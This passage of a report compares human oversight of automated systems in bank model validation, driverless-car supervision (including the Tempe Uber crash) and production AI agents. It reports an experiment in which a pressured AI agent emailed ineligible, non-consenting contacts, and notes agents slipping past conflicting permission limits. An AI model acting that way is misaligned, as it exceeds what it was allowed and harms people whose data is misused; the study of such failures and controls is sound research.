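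The inventory is also harder to keep. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, report that 20,000 employees at BNY are building agents on an internal platform, which supports more than 125 live uses of AI. They write that many institutions struggle to say which agents are running and what those agents may do. Mike Hsu formerly led the OCC. He and two co-authors now belong to MLCommons, the group behind the paper's proposal, so they have an interest in showing that a standard is missing.

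They propose that a bank make a testable claim about each agent *as installed*: how much it does on its own, where it may work, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. Changing the model or adding a tool could invalidate the claim. Claims about human approval would also be testable, and would fail if the logs showed people approving everything automatically. The proposal is a working draft, but it focuses on what a bank can access. Validators can examine the bank's own prompts, tools, permissions and logs as thoroughly as they examine a scorecard.

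Risk officers can send the scorecard back to its developers for retraining. They cannot do this with a rented model, but they can refuse it, narrow its use or add controls around it.

### Nine interviews from 2023

For *Approaching Emergent Risks*, McGee (2024) interviewed nine people in UK finance, each from a different firm, about how their firms managed these risks. The interviews took place between June and August 2023, before most of the agents that Hsu and colleagues describe existed. Most interviewees worked in asset or wealth management, one worked in an investment bank, and none worked in insurance. None belonged to a risk team, so the interviews show how developers and managers regarded the checks, not how validators did.

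One firm avoided AI. Four had added it to existing processes, mostly to improve investment predictions, and saw no need to change their risk management. "Black box models have been going for 30 years," a developer said. The other four used AI for new purposes, such as summarising client calls, and had adapted their procedures by adding more audits, more training or a way to return to manual work.

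All the firms using AI relied on a person to check its output. An investment manager was not worried about machine-generated trades because "ultimately the override catches it as it happens". The same manager and three other participants pointed out that convincing but wrong output can fool people. McGee concludes that human oversight was a robust defence for the firms with simpler uses. He had no data on errors caught or missed, so the interviews show only that people in those firms believed it was.

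The firms also made the developers and product managers closest to the model mainly responsible for managing AI risk, while risk committees set the rules and carried out audits. One developer found that committee members had trouble following complex models, so he gave them detailed explanations. That may have been the best available option, but a committee that learns how a model works from its developer will find it hard to challenge the developer's account, which the faulty scorecard with the reassuring note required.

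None of the firms wanted AI to act on its own or to reach clients without a human check. The firms were therefore confident in human review partly because they had kept AI away from the work where review would be hardest.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

For 15 years, US validators worked from guidance known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it in April 2011, and the FDIC adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, which now defines effective challenge. The OCC also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

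The agencies expect SR 26-2 to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say that it sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

They left generative AI and AI agents out of scope because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, they told banks to decide on suitable controls for such systems through their own risk management. Validators therefore have no shared guidance for these systems. In 2025 Bhattacharyya and colleagues could base their tests for generative models on SR 11-7. A validator who wants to delay a chatbot today has to rely on the bank's own policy, which the bank can change.

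One argument for the exclusion is that rules written for scorecards could have produced a lot of paperwork about training data that no bank can see. One of McGee's participants, a product manager, had already said that traditional frameworks did not fit and that his firm was not "forcefitting" them. But in October 2025 the banks' own trade group, the Consumer Bankers Association, asked the government to clarify how the existing guidance applied to AI (CBA, 2025). American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out the concerns about agents themselves. Hsu and colleagues think the exclusion has also made it harder for regulators to discuss agents with banks.

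Part of the gap closed on 4 November 2026, when the OCC, which regulates national banks, published a framework for its examiners and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for everything it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework is mainly about the generative systems and agents that SR 26-2 omits. The OCC disclosed that it had prepared the document with AI assistance and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it.

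The framework ranks systems by what could go wrong and how much they do without human help. A simple rule-following agent that can start payments may need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. These criteria are better than those in SR 26-2, which covers a statistical model that scores a borrower but not an agent that recommends a decision on the same loan.

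The OCC distinguishes a person who approves each action beforehand from one who monitors and can step in. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the monitor should have the authority and the "practical ability to intervene". But the framework guides examiners and imposes no requirements on banks.

Hong Kong's securities regulator went further in a 2024 circular on generative language models, which requires licensed firms of every size to validate models for high-risk uses, test their robustness, have a person review the output before it reaches the user, and disclose that the user is dealing with AI. The circular covers firms such as asset managers, so it is not an exact counterpart to US banking guidance, but it shows that a financial regulator can set duties for a technology that is still changing.

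### An agent under pressure in Hong Kong

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) tested how an AI agent would behave at a small company subject to that circular. He simulated a wealth management firm with 38 staff, a compliance consultant who worked two days a month, and 415 invented contact records. The agent could search the contacts, look up portfolios, open documents and send emails, but no emails left the simulation.

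Its job was to send quarterly performance updates. The firm could legally send them only to current clients who counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main comparison, 14 contacts qualified. Under Hong Kong law, using someone's personal data for direct marketing without consent carries a fine of up to HK$500,000 and up to three years in prison.

Voroshilov wrote two versions of the agent's standing instructions, neither of which mentioned the law. One listed the task and the three conditions, while the other described the agent only as helping "with client communications and quarterly reporting".

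Each time the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained that it had reached too few people. The manager sent six such messages, and the strongest included "I need a serious number by end of day." The manager never told the agent to ignore a condition or named anyone to add. If the agent asked whom to include, the manager told it to use its judgement.

| Instructions | Runs in which the agent searched too widely | Runs in which it emailed ineligible people |
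|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The abstract gives two breaches for the stated conditions, but that was the result after three messages. After six there were four.

When its instructions included the conditions, the agent often objected. It told the manager that the number of eligible people mattered, not the size of the database, and in one run it cited Hong Kong's privacy law unprompted. Without the conditions, it emailed up to 220 people. Voroshilov says 94% of those 220 lacked demonstrable consent, but his own count is 131 people, or 60%. The 94% figure matches the share who were ineligible for any reason.

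The difference between 4 and 13 breaches is too large to be due to chance. It is good evidence that this agent needed to be told the firm's rules, but not that pressure made it break them, because no run combined the vague instructions with an undemanding manager. An agent that was not told the rules might have emailed too many people even without pressure.

Voroshilov then added four controls to the vague set-up: a statement of purpose repeated at every turn, a contact search limited to eligible clients, a log, and a check before each email. The agent broke no rules in any of the 15 runs, and in 13 of them it reached all 14 eligible clients. When he kept only the log and the final check, the agent tried to email ineligible people between two and twelve times per run. The check stopped every attempt, but in two runs the agent reached nobody.

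He describes each control as sufficient by itself, but his tests do not show this. The log did not change the agent's behavior, he never tested the restricted search alone, and four breaches still occurred when the original instructions stated the purpose. His evidence better supports using the restricted search and the final check together with the other controls. He also sells advice on AI governance in Hong Kong and scored all the runs himself. Nearly all the runs used one DeepSeek model, though two with OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the same kind of failure.

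Every email was accurate and well written. A compliance officer who reviewed them one at a time, as the circular requires for high-risk uses, would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was the list of recipients. In the earlier arithmetic, a review rate of 100% could still give a detection rate of zero. Someone comparing the recipients with the client records would have seen the problem at once.

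Even with clear instructions and no pressure, about a tenth of recipients could not be shown to be eligible, because duplicate records contradicted each other. The model's developer would not have found this problem by evaluating the model. The firm's records also affected which rule the agent broke. When ignoring consent would have enlarged the list from 8 to 140 people, the agent ignored it in all 15 runs. With different records, the agent followed the consent rule and relaxed the rule on professional investors.

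### Bank examiners and embedded evaluators

Bank validators work for the bank, while examiners check it on the government's behalf. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, received a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers in September. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

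AI developers have recently borrowed the idea. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would get access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

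| | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCC examiners | All of a bank's affairs, by law | Examination findings stay confidential, but the OCC publishes final enforcement orders | The OCC can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice |
| METR at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto but can redact narrowly | No blocking power announced |
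| Four groups at OpenAI | What each agreement covers | Their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential material and ask for delays | No blocking power announced |

Examiners therefore have legal force but work mostly in private. The embedded evaluators depend on the company's consent but can inform the public and criticise the company, as METR has done. In November it published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and separately said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusion.

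Examiners' powers depend on politics and on their own expertise. An examiner usually begins with a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that the bank fix a problem, and the agency can escalate to enforcement. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* describes revisions meant to focus examiners on issues that materially affect a bank's safety or legal compliance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that raise the bar for criticising banks, and warned that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. CBA, on the banks' side, wants agencies to close gaps in their staff's knowledge of AI, which it blames for "ungrounded concerns".

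CBA also asked that banks be allowed to share supervisory information with suppliers whose help they need to answer an examiner. Only the supplier may be able to answer an examiner's question about a rented model, and confidentiality can keep the bank from passing the question on.

### Access, independence and a model that stays the same

Alignment researchers often design evaluations from the position of a developer, who can inspect a model's internals, retrain it and decide when to release the next model. A bank that rents the model can do none of these things. How much this matters depends on the failure. The bank can discover that an agent is emailing the wrong people without access to the model's internals. But if training had caused the model to behave badly only in rare circumstances, the bank's own tests would probably miss it, and the bank would have to trust the supplier or an evaluator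 with deeper access.

A bank's validators can be entirely separate from the team that wants the model and still be only partly independent, because both groups depend on the supplier's account of how it works. Reports from evaluators embedded at the developer could give the validators a second source. But those evaluators study the developer's models and research, while the bank needs to know about a particular version used with the bank's own prompts, tools and customer records.

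The assumption of a stable model fails most clearly, and the cost is easy to estimate. If a system makes no serious error in *n* independent tests, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Ahmadi Achachlouei uses this formula to show that 12 error-free results are compatible with an error rate of 22%, and that it takes 299 to get the figure below 1%. If a person needs ten minutes to grade each result, one round of 299 would take about 50 hours. If the supplier changes the model every two months and the bank repeats the test each time, grading would take about 300 hours a year for a single use. BNY reports 125 uses, which would require about 20 full-time graders.

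A bank could avoid most of that work by reserving this level of testing for cases where an error would be costly, as the OCC's tiers imply, but it would then know much less about the other cases.

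## Safety drivers and remote operators of automated vehicles

Someone supervising an automated car in traffic may have only two or three seconds to correct it, while a bank validator can spend days on a model and a radiologist can go back to a scan. Test cars record their speed and their operator's actions to a fraction of a second, so crash investigators can measure how much time the operator had to step in and see what they did in that time.

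### In the driver's seat and in the office

A safety driver is a professional who sits behind the wheel of a test vehicle and takes over when the software is about to make a mistake. The owner of a car with a driver-assistance system does much the same job without pay and usually without training. A remote operator works in an office and either sends guidance to the car's software or drives the car over a mobile network.

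SAE International's standard scale of vehicle automation runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system despite its name. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself under set conditions, such as on mapped city streets, and should stop safely by itself when it cannot continue. Companies testing Level 4 vehicles often put a safety driver inside because the software may not yet do this reliably.

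*Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of remote work. In tele-driving, the operator has a steering wheel, pedals and live video. In tele-assistance, the operator picks a command such as "bypass from left", and the car determines how to carry it out.

| | Where the person sits | Main task | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | In a test vehicle | Take over before the car does something dangerous | Weeks or months |
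| Owner | In their own car | The same | Often none beyond a driving licence |
| Remote assistant | In an office | Advise a car that is stuck or unsure | Varies by company |
| Remote driver | In an office | Steer and brake over the network | A course in remote driving |

The safety driver and the owner are there to prevent crashes. A remote assistant mostly helps a car that has already slowed or stopped, so a slow answer may hold up traffic without causing a collision.

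### Safety drivers in China

Chu, Zong and colleagues (2023), in *Work with AI and Work for AI*, interviewed 26 safety drivers who between them had worked for eight Chinese companies. The interviews took place between March and July 2022 and lasted about an hour each. Nine had left the job. Many of the drivers had previously driven taxis or trucks or worked for ride-hailing apps, and few had a technical background.

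Safety drivers mainly had to judge whether the car could handle what was ahead and, if not, brake, accelerate or steer. Engineers used records of these takeovers to find defects. Taking over early keeps the car safe, but it prevents engineers from learning what the software would have done, which gave the companies a reason to want fewer takeovers. One driver's company wanted staff to be "less sensitive to takeovers" for this reason, while another company told staff to take over as soon as anything felt wrong.

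Drivers generally followed such guidance when the road was calm and ignored it in an emergency. Most (21 of 26) said they would rather take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right. Chu and colleagues point out that a wrong takeover can itself cause harm.

Nearly all the drivers (24) said that supervising the car took more attention than driving it. One called the work "very brain-intensive" and was exhausted by evening. Few said their attention slipped, although laboratory studies often find that it does. Busy city streets and regular breaks may explain the difference, since the drivers rarely worked for more than an hour at a stretch. The researchers also acknowledge that drivers may have been unwilling to admit lapses. That is a serious possibility, because eight drivers said their companies punished or even fired drivers for accidents.

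Software updates made the safety drivers' job harder. Engineers gave drivers only a rough idea of what had changed, and the drivers learned the rest in traffic. One driver almost hit an obstacle after an engineer told him the car was fixed.

Under Chinese traffic law at the time, the safety driver was legally responsible for the car. If the software broke a traffic rule, the driver lost points on their licence. The company could offer money but could not restore the points. Two-thirds of the drivers thought their company's own rules on responsibility were unfair. One driver explained that a driver who takes over just before a crash may be blamed for being involved, but a driver who doesn't take over has failed to do the job.

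Some companies accepted full responsibility if the car crashed without human interference. That protected drivers from blame for the software's mistakes, but it also gave them a reason to keep their hands off the wheel when a crash was imminent. Drivers said they would grab it anyway because, as one put it, "Takeover better than an accident."

### Owners supervising Full Self-Driving

The supervisors in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) were 17 Tesla owners and users in the US and Canada, interviewed between March and July 2024. All had used Full Self-Driving for at least six months, and 15 reported using it at least 90% of the time.

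Safety drivers described a new kind of work. One said that watching the traffic while also checking how the car responded to it felt like having "almost 2 sets of drivers". Another called it "babysitting". A third said that at a familiar intersection the car behaved the same way 98 times out of 100 and then, "out of the blue", did something different. Most of a driver's experience at such an intersection therefore suggests that watching is unnecessary.

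Many drivers found long journeys less tiring with the system on. One admitted falling asleep on the highway, and another said drivers could "zone out" and forget about driving. One said, "You are the only person responsible for your safety." Several had received no instruction and learned from online videos or other users. Like the Chinese safety drivers, they might have to relearn how the car behaved after an update.

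The professionals reported heightened attention, while some of the owners reported drifting off. Training, short shifts and the fear of losing a job could have kept the professionals alert, and monotonous highways could have made the owners drowsy. Neither study measured attention, so the interviews cannot show which of these factors mattered. Mukherjee and colleagues recruited largely through social media and referrals, so their participants were probably more enthusiastic about the system than the average owner. Tesla has changed the software since 2024, so the specific errors the participants described may no longer occur.

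### How far a car travels during an intervention

To intervene, a person has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and move a hand or foot, and then the vehicle has to respond. A car travelling at 45 mph covers about 20 metres every second during these five steps. The times below are invented but plausible for an attentive driver who meets something unexpected.

| Step | Time | Distance at 45 mph |
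|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is in the road | 1.0 s | 20 m |
| Understand that it is moving into the car's path | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Decide to brake | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Move a foot to the pedal and press | 0.5 s | 10 m |
| Wait for the brakes to take effect | 0.2 s | 4 m |
| Total before the car slows | 2.5 s | 50 m |

The full stopping distance is

distance = v × t + v² / 2a,

where v is the speed, t is the total time for the five steps and a is the deceleration. With braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 29 metres to stop, or 79 in all. If the driver first spends two seconds looking at a phone, the total rises to about 119 metres. At 25 mph, an attentive driver would need only 37 metres.

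In the example, the car covers most of the distance while the person is still noticing and understanding the problem. How long that takes depends on where the person is looking and whether the car gives a warning. A better brake pedal shortens only the last steps.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator was in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

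| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down until about 1 s before impact |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Receives no alert |
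| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Travelling at 39 mph | Takes the steering wheel |

She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software discarded its record of Herzberg's earlier movements each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. If the maximum braking allowed could not prevent a collision, the car was not designed to brake hard just to soften the impact.

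The car travelled about 23 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. With the timings in the example above, an operator who first noticed the danger at the start of that time would still have been working out what was happening at impact. The car's operator took about 1.7 seconds from looking up to pressing the brake. The car therefore relied on a person to prevent the crash when too little time was left to do so.

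A watchful operator could have reacted before the car recognised the emergency. Herzberg was about 107 metres away when the sensors first detected her, and the driver in the example needs 79 metres to stop. She becomes visible on the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night found that people could see much better than the video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

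The operator had been streaming a television show and was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She was trained and had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue or impairment.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber could have reviewed video of its operators but rarely did. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

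The NTSB called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which is automation bias in a person whose job is to watch. Uber could therefore have expected some operators to stop watching, even though it could not know which one or when. Blaming only the operator would leave out Uber's part in the accident, which was the most preventable.

### Steering from another building

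Remote drivers have the added difficulty of seeing the road late and not feeling the car move. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) studied 25 remote drivers at Vay, which operates remotely driven cars in Las Vegas. During training, a safety driver sat in the car and could override the remote driver. The safety driver was supervising another person, so the study separates the difficulty of driving remotely from the errors of self-driving software.

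Over about 14,300 kilometres, safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake, or about once every 78 kilometres. In 69 cases, the remote driver had not responded properly to another road user or an obstacle. In 41, the car was about to leave its lane, and in 35 the remote driver braked too late for a sign or signal.

The late braking shows that someone can notice and understand a problem and still fail to correct it. Drivers with less than 200 kilometres of remote experience were responsible for 27 of these cases, and in 25 of them the driver had seen the stop sign or traffic light and called it out but did not brake adequately. In Hans and Adamy's *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025), 11 of 19 remote drivers said braking was a challenge, partly because they could not feel the car slow down.

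With practice, interventions became much rarer over the first 400 kilometres and then levelled off. Few of the mistakes were dangerous, and only two of the 183 had a significant chance of damaging the car. Vay employs Hans, however, and the analysis leaves out interventions caused by technical failures, so it doesn't measure how often poor connections caused trouble. The cars also drove only in daylight and dry weather, on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less.

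### What companies disclosed about remote staff

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often these staff help their vehicles (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026).

Waymo (2026), the leading robotaxi company, says it has about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. The company says the agents give advice and do not drive. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that they work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) noted that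 no other company in the inquiry used overseas staff.

Nobody outside the company can tell whether 70 agents are enough without knowing how many requests they receive. If each request took one minute, 70 agents could answer 4,200 an hour, more than one for every vehicle in the fleet. But if 1,000 vehicles needed help at once, the last would wait about 14 minutes. A ratio of agents to vehicles that works on an ordinary day could therefore be too low when many vehicles have the same problem at the same time.

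Markey's office focused on latency, the delay in the connection. Waymo reported an average of 150 milliseconds each way for US staff and 250 for staff overseas. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, while Tesla and Aurora gave no figures. At 45 mph, a car travels five metres in 250 milliseconds. That could matter a lot to a remote driver, and the office cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no equivalent threshold for remote advice. An adviser who joins without knowing what has just happened may need many seconds to understand the scene, so a quarter of a second of latency is probably a small part of the total delay.

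Tesla's remote staff can drive a vehicle themselves at up to 10 mph. The limit is a sensible precaution, because a car at that speed moves little more than a metre in 300 milliseconds.

The companies said their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But an NTSB investigation cited by Markey's office found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote operator. This shows that a vehicle can fail to catch an operator's mistake, though one incident is little evidence of how often this happens. The office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence had contributed, but gave no evidence for either.

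The US had no federal standards for remote assistance when the inquiry ended in March. Markey planned a bill covering operators' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026).

### Cars that stop without being rescued

Engineers reasonably respond to worries about slow humans by arguing that a vehicle should not need a human in an emergency. They design it to reach a "minimal risk condition", a reasonably safe state such as a stop at the roadside, when its driving system fails or it loses its connection. The remote operator then only helps the car get moving again, so a delay of a minute is inconvenient but seldom deadly.

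The Tempe investigation offers some of the best evidence that automatic braking can act when a person cannot. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its braking switched on. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car avoided her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. It could avoid her without stopping completely because slowing down gave her time to get out of its path.

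Volvo tested its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But NTSB also describes a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, in which a standard car of the same model either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber told NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

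Tener and Lanir cite Waymo findings that its vehicles had 0.41 crashes per million miles in ordinary traffic, compared with 2.78 for human drivers. The figures come from the company and reflect everything about its driving, including remote help, so they do not isolate the benefit of safe stops. But they suggest that a car with no one at the wheel can handle most sudden hazards.

Stopping can itself be unsafe, for example in a tunnel or a fast lane. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Some of the Chinese safety drivers said that overcautious software made such collisions more likely.

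A vehicle must also detect when it needs to stop. A lost connection is easy to detect, but in Tempe the software reported no fault, and it confidently predicted the wrong path until the last 1.2 seconds. A fallback triggered only when the system detects its own failure would not have started any sooner. Volvo's separate braking system could have helped because it had its own way of detecting pedestrians.

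### When a stop button comes too late

In the off-switch game, the human decides instantly and a halted robot causes no loss. On the road, a person can stop the car before a collision only if they can see the danger early enough to complete all five steps. Remote operation adds network delay and any wait for a free operator.

Uber's operator had a working brake pedal, steering wheel and button to switch off the automated system, and an alert person could probably have used them in time. Uber's mistake was to make her the main protection against a sudden hazard while removing the second operator and leaving Volvo's emergency brakes off. Another stop button would not have helped her, but an earlier warning or independent brakes might have.

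People are better suited to decisions that can wait, such as whether a stopped car may cross a solid line to get around a fallen branch. A programmer redirecting a software agent mid-task may also have time to think, if the agent has not yet done anything irreversible.

A company can test its stop button before relying on it. It could stage unannounced hazards on a closed track late in a shift and time how long operators take to correct the car. If the slowest operators need three seconds and the system gives them 1.2, the company needs a safeguard that works without them.

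## Engineering teams running AI agents in production

Unlike a car in traffic, most AI agents in business software can wait for their operator to think, because users will often wait minutes for a result. Engineers can therefore decide in advance when an agent must stop for a person and which actions it can take.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most complete account of those decisions. From April to November 2025, the researchers interviewed the engineers behind 20 agents, 14 of them in full production and six in final pilots. They also surveyed people who build agents and received 306 responses. The main survey results cover only the 86 responses that described a system in production or in a pilot.

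### What the main figures count

Respondents could skip any question, so the survey percentages have different and sometimes small denominators.

| Finding | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Runs at most 10 steps before it needs input | 68% | 60 survey systems |
| Runs at most 4 steps before it needs input | 47% | The same 60 |
| Uses people to check quality | 74% | 31 survey systems |
| Uses a second AI model to check quality | 52% | The same 31 |
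| Has no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with expected answers | 75% | 20 interview cases |
| Follows a workflow that engineers laid out beforehand | 80% | The same 20 |

Pan and colleagues describe the 68% as agents that run at most ten steps "before human intervention". The survey question was looser. Respondents reported how many steps could run until the agent needed input from its user, which could be a person or another program. An agent that looks up a holiday policy in three steps, answers and waits for the next question would count towards the 68%, although nobody is supervising it. The interviews are better evidence that the limits are deliberate, because engineers said they gave up some capability to keep control.

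The 74% also means only that 23 of 31 teams used some human checking. The paper's abstract says these teams "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system. The human methods included expert review, users checking citations, and red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. The figure doesn't measure how often people reviewed outputs, so a team whose experts tested the agent once before release could have ticked the same box as a team that reads every output. Even if the 31 teams were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere between about 57% and 86%.

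The researchers recruited a non-random sample through their own contacts and at events for people who build agents, and they looked for deployments that worked. They found that prototypes and research systems ran for more steps than deployed ones, which is consistent with teams tightening the limits before release. But they did not study a comparable group of failed deployments, so they cannot show that short runs made the successful ones work.

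### An agent that prepares insurance approvals

One of the 20 agents, labeled C01, helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for a patient's care. It always looks up the patient's coverage first, then reviews whether the care is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to carry out each task, but the engineers set the goals and the sequence.

A second AI model then scores its confidence in each output. Experts check all the outputs with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores.

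An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 requests, 60 of which contain an error. The second model gives low scores to 200 requests, including 40 of the faulty ones. Experts read those 200 and a random 5% of the other 800 (40 requests). On average, they see 41 of the 60 errors, or 68%, while reading 24% of the requests. If they had picked all 240 at random, they would have seen about 14 errors.

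The other 19 errors get through because the second model was confident about them. The random sample is meant to catch such errors, but a sample of 40 has about a 36% chance of containing none of the 20 errors in that group. The team would have to combine several batches to trust a clean result.

Nobody can quickly establish the right answer for an insurance request, whereas a team whose agent writes software can run the program and its tests within minutes. The C01 team learns about a mistake from its consequences, such as a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. These appear late and can be hard to interpret, since an insurer may be slow for reasons unrelated to the agent. Until then, the experts' opinion serves as ground truth, as it did for the radiologists at Urbanside. The team also could not use a public test set, so it spent months collecting and labelling its own data.

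### Read-only access, sandboxes and narrow tools

Alignment papers often rely on training to make the model unwilling to do harm, or on a person to watch it and step in. Many of the interviewed teams instead removed the agent's ability to take the harmful action.

| Control | Teams | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 6 | The agent changing a live system | An engineer acts on a wrong diagnosis |
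| A sandbox, meaning an isolated copy of the system | 3 | Untested changes reaching users | The tests miss a fault |
| A layer of simplified tools over the real ones | 1 | The agent calling internal functions directly | The agent misuses a tool it is allowed to use |
| The same access rights as the agent's user | 1 | The agent opening files its user may not see | Tools and documents have conflicting permissions |

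One agent with read-only access helps site reliability engineers, who keep online services running. It diagnoses an incident, writes a bug report and proposes a plan, which an engineer carries out. A wrong diagnosis does not harm the service until somebody acts on it, so the engineer, unlike Uber's operator, does not have to catch the agent during a harmful action.

Another agent moves programs to a newer version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It was the only one of the 20 that could explore freely. It works in a sandbox that mirrors the real system, and its changes go live only after automated tests pass. The team could give it this much freedom because mistakes were easy to detect and stayed inside the sandbox.

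Review reduces the number of errors that escape, while read-only access limits the damage each error can do by itself. That limit weakens as engineers come to rely on the agent, because an engineer who carries out every proposed plan without checking it has in effect given the agent permission to change the system. Read-only access also doesn't protect secrets. Among the roughly 30 systems for which respondents answered the question, 69% retrieved confidential data.

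Alignment researchers know about such controls. Google DeepMind's safety strategy, for example, includes access restrictions and monitoring in case training fails to produce a well-behaved model. The bigger difference between the two groups is what they expect the controls to withstand. The interviewed teams were mainly guarding against mistakes, and a restriction that stops a confused agent may not stop a capable one that is looking for a way around it. The team that copied its users' access rights found that agents could get past those limits where permissions conflicted, even without any sign of bad intent.

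Users of general-purpose agents often have to choose the restrictions themselves. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Whether practitioners let an agent act depended on the scope and risk of the action, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. They were wary of letting agents take destructive actions or access sensitive data. The researchers warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue and that software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

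Letting users write the rules in advance may not be an improvement. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules written by the users blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it. But people had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached. An engineering team can at least test a restriction on many cases before release, which a user writing a rule for the day's work is unlikely to do.

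### Testing a product without an answer key

Fifteen of the 20 interview cases had no benchmark. Their teams compared versions of the agent on real users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in use. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data, and others customised the agent so heavily for each client that one test set would not have worked for all of them. Of the five teams that built a benchmark, one had experts label cases from scratch and four adapted material they already had, such as support tickets and logs.

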